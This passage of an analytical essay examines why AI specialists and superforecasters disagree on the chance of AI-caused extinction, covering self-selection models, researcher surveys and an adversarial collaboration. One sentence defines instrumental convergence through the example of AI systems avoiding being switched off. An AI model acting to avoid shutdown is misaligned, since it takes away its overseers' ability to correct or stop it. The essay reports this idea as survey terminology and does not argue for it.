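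Not all of that difference comes from who chose to attend. Respondents to the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges, five of them above 20%. AI had also advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys. A question with identical wording gives a fairer comparison. In the audience, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The years still differ, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but the title of the talk very likely influenced who attended.

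### What AI researchers say

The 5% comes from a survey designed more carefully to limit self-selection. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to nearly everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They described the survey vaguely, so that people worried about AI would be no more likely to reply, and offered $50 to participants. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate, and their checks found no response bias large enough to change the results much. The median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in two versions of the question and 10% in a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause.

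The vague invitation was sensible, because sceptics may refuse to answer a survey whose premise they reject. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI research, declined to take part in an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and called it a "biased questionnaire". The researchers pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, but only three did, too few to show whether people like Dreyfus would have changed the results.

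The researchers in the larger survey had chosen to work on AI rather than on its dangers. Their median was still higher than the 3% that the tournament's AI specialists gave for extinction by 2100, partly because their question also counted severe disempowerment. Self-selection should, if anything, have lowered their median, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a good reason not to build it. Kestin and Soares also mention this possibility.

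The best evidence against the claim that self-selection explains the specialists' numbers is that an estimate of 3% or 5% for AI is ordinary among people who never chose to study the risk, and among members of the public who answer in percentages. Superforecasters are the unusual group. Self-selection may well explain why people at a summit say 25%.

### Does knowledge cause worry, or worry knowledge?

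Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about the dangers of AI gave higher estimates. A defender of the specialists would say this is because thinking about the subject reveals how serious it is, while a sceptic would say that people think about it because they are already worried.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another term was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.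 Of those who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, specialists give higher estimates because they know more, and their estimates need no correction for self-selection. But worried people are also more likely to seek out this research, and someone who finds the first article silly will probably never reach the one that explains instrumental convergence. Either process would produce a correlation between familiarity with the research and higher estimates.

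The correlation also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. They knew the terms much better than the others and were far more worried, so about ten people may have produced much of the correlation. A correlation among the academics alone would be more informative.

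Field also ran an experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned people to read one of four short passages and asked for their views before and after. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only mild evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because the reading took less than five minutes and just 87 people got that far in the survey.

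The Harvard event gave people more exposure to the subject, with a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine chose a higher range afterwards and none chose a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two chose a lower range and none chose a higher one.

So an hour of argument can raise newcomers' estimates, at least for the rest of the evening. But the event had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A good talk by a sceptic might have lowered the same people's estimates by as much. The event therefore shows that people can be persuaded, but not that knowledge brings them closer to the truth.

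In the Harvard survey, attendees who already knew a lot about the subject didn't arrive with higher estimates than those who knew little, though they should have if knowledge raises concern. This supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because the newcomers who attended weren't typical. Someone who knew nothing about AI risk and wasn't worried about it would probably have stayed at home, so the comparison leaves out the people who matter most to it.

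A university could measure both effects with an oversubscribed course on catastrophic risks. It would ask all its students to estimate these risks, fill the course by lottery, and ask again a year later. The initial difference between applicants and other students would measure self-selection. The later difference between applicants who got a place and those who didn't would measure the course's effect on their estimates.

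### How far could self-selection move an average?

Without such data, we can still use a simple model to see how large the effect of self-selection could be. In this model, the log-odds that potential specialists give for some catastrophe follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two-thirds of them give odds within a factor of 4.5 of the median. The most worried tenth then enter the field.

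In a normal distribution, the average of the top tenth is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off (0.1755) divided by 0.1, or 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, that is about 2.6, which multiplies the odds by about 14. If the middle estimate in the pool is 0.38%, the new specialists' estimates will centre on about 5% before they have learned anything.

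Few people choose a career by worry alone, because salary, talent and chance matter too. Suppose a score combining these factors decides who enters, and r is the correlation between this score and a person's log-odds. The shift is then r times as large as it would be if worry alone decided. The table shows the resulting ratio of the specialists' odds to the pool's.

| Share of the pool that enters | Worry alone decides (r = 1) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.25 |
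|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| A tenth | 14 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| A hundredth | 55 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

The tournament's AI specialists gave odds about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Self-selection could explain all of that difference if one person in a hundred enters the field and worry moderately affects who does, but very little of it if worry hardly matters. Nobody has measured how much worry matters (r). The standard deviation is also uncertain. It may be higher than 1.5, in which case the same degree of self-selection would produce a larger difference. Even excluding superforecasters who answered zero, the group's highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times its lowest.

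In this model, specialists come from the same pool as everyone else, so if everyone shares a bias that makes catastrophe seem unlikely, specialists had it too before they joined. The offset argument does not account for this. If the shared bias is b and the effect of self-selection is s, both in log-odds, the outsiders' estimate is b below the truth and the specialists' is s − b above it. The gap between the groups is s, whatever b is.

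If nobody learns anything after joining, we can't infer how biased outsiders are from the size of the disagreement. The midpoint between the two groups' estimates is right only if b is half of s. If b equals s, the specialists' two errors cancel and their estimate is correct. If b is larger than s, both groups' estimates are too low.

### Combining 0.38% and 3%

Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. In log-odds, these are −5.57 and −3.48, and their midpoint is −4.52, or about 1.1%. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed errors. The two factors in each row multiply to about 8.1, the ratio between the groups' odds.

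| Specialists' odds are too high by a factor of | Superforecasters' odds are too low by a factor of | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 1 (no error) | 0.38% |
| 4.8 | 1.7 | 0.64% |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1% |
| 1.7 | 4.8 | 1.8% |
| 1 (no error) | 8.1 | 3% |

Every row fits the tournament's results equally well, so choosing the middle one requires evidence about the errors from outside the tournament. That evidence would also let us check the argument, because correcting each group's figure separately should give the same answer. Dividing the specialists' 3% by the model's factor of 14 gives 0.22%, which is lower than the superforecasters' uncorrected figure. Either the factor is too large for these specialists, or the superforecasters' figure is also too high.

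The truth needn't lie between the two groups' figures, as Karger stressed when he argued against splitting the difference. The gap between the figures doesn't reflect errors that both groups share. In the survey after the tournament, the midpoint between the groups' medians for extinction from AI was about 0.7%, and it rose to 2.5% when they had to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. If both groups expected AGI too late, correcting that error could raise the midpoint above even the specialists' original 2%.

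### Explaining away the other side

Specialists who say that superforecasters have normalcy bias, and superforecasters who say that specialists are self-selected, each give a reason the other group might be wrong without showing that it is. There is almost no limit to such reasons. Yudkowsky's chapter alone covers nine biases, and anyone who wants a larger correction can look for more. But nine small biases, some of which raise estimates, may add up to less than one large one, so counting biases is a poor way to judge how large the correction should be.

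Some people think the two sides' motives differ enough to break this symmetry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on the later project that brought AI sceptics together with a worried group. A commenter on the report pointed out that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe they are right, because that would make them among the most important people in history. A superforecaster would lose little by raising her estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

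This has some merit, but we can't infer the size of an error from a motive. Many specialists must also strongly wish to be wrong, since they would die in the catastrophe too. Another commenter noted that sceptics can simply point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it in several steps. The specialists' case would therefore look more speculative than the sceptics' even if it were correct.

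Insensitivity to scope, psychic numbing and compassion fade concern how much people care about a disaster, not how likely they think it is, so they aren't among the outsiders' biases that might offset the self-selection of specialists.

The form of the question may matter more than either group's bias. When members of the public answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events, their median for extinction from AI fell by about 13 in log-odds. If the same treatment moved the AI specialists only a sixth as far, their 3% would become about 0.3%, which is lower than the figure superforecasters gave in percentages. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from such a large effect. They also think a radical drop is unlikely because people who have thought more about AI risk give higher numbers. They may be right, but those people also answered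 in percentages.

### Why didn't debate close the gap?

Months of argument in the tournament mostly didn't bring the two groups together, although one might expect that to happen if they differed only because of biases that each could recognise in the other. The later project on AI was more intensive, with eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. In log-odds, the gap shrank from 5.8 to 5.3, and many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments they had heard.

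This doesn't show which side was biased. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had worked with their opponents on other questions said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. People are often reluctant to abandon a position they have defended, whether or not it is correct.

The project gives some idea of what the two sides disagreed about. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which a defender of the specialists might call normalcy bias. The worried group began with the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The two sides relied on different parts of the past, and neither choice is obviously an error in reasoning.

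That affects how we should combine their numbers. If we think each group has distorted the same evidence by the same amount in opposite directions, we should take the midpoint in log-odds between 0.12% and 20%, which is 1.7%. If we think one group has the right view of the world but can't tell which, we should give the two figures equal weight, and their ordinary average is about 10%. This second estimate is nearly six times the first and doesn't involve any biases cancelling. Anyone who says the truth is "somewhere in the middle" needs to specify which estimate they mean.

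Both groups also relied on their peers, and whether those peers would change their minds about AI was one of the most informative things either group could learn. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the members of the worried group, so many of them probably moved in the same circles. In the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, as we would expect of people who mostly talk to others who share their fears. Self-selection may therefore continue to raise specialists' estimates after they join the field, because the people they consult chose the field for similar reasons. Superforecasters also have a close community, which could lower their estimates in the same way.

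### Is a partial offset plausible?

The best case for a partial offset rests on mistakes people have actually made rather than on a list of biases, and it holds even if the two groups' errors are unequal. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress by more than the specialists did, and their usual method starts from a past that contains no advanced AI. The specialists come from a community that attracts worried people. It is reasonable to think that the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI is too low and the specialists' is too high. If the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is too low by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.5, the actual chance is between about 0.6% and 0.9%. The specialists' estimate would still need most of the correction, but anyone using the superforecasters' figure would have to raise it by half or more.

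The best case against raising the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is that they had already heard the specialists' arguments. They read them for months, and could earn money by predicting what other well-informed people would conclude. Their estimate already reflects whatever they found convincing, so raising it because specialists disagree would count the same evidence twice, unless we can name something the superforecasters ignored or misunderstood. We can name AI's speed, but most of their reasons for doubting extinction were about what would happen after advanced AI arrived, and nothing since the forecasts has shown those reasons to be wrong.

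The specialists can make the same reply, since they also read the superforecasters' arguments and still gave 3%. But they have a harder time explaining why the superforecasters, who have a good record of weighing other people's evidence, found the specialists' evidence so unpersuasive. Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't seem to be the reason, because the sceptics in the later project could summarise the worried group's arguments well and remained unconvinced.

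Even if these biases were shown to partly offset the specialists' self-selection, that finding would apply only to AI. The superforecasters' mistakes about language models don't show whether they underestimate the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics, for which they also gave lower estimates than the specialists. Adjusting their climate technology forecasts on the assumption that outsiders expect too little change would have made those forecasts worse.
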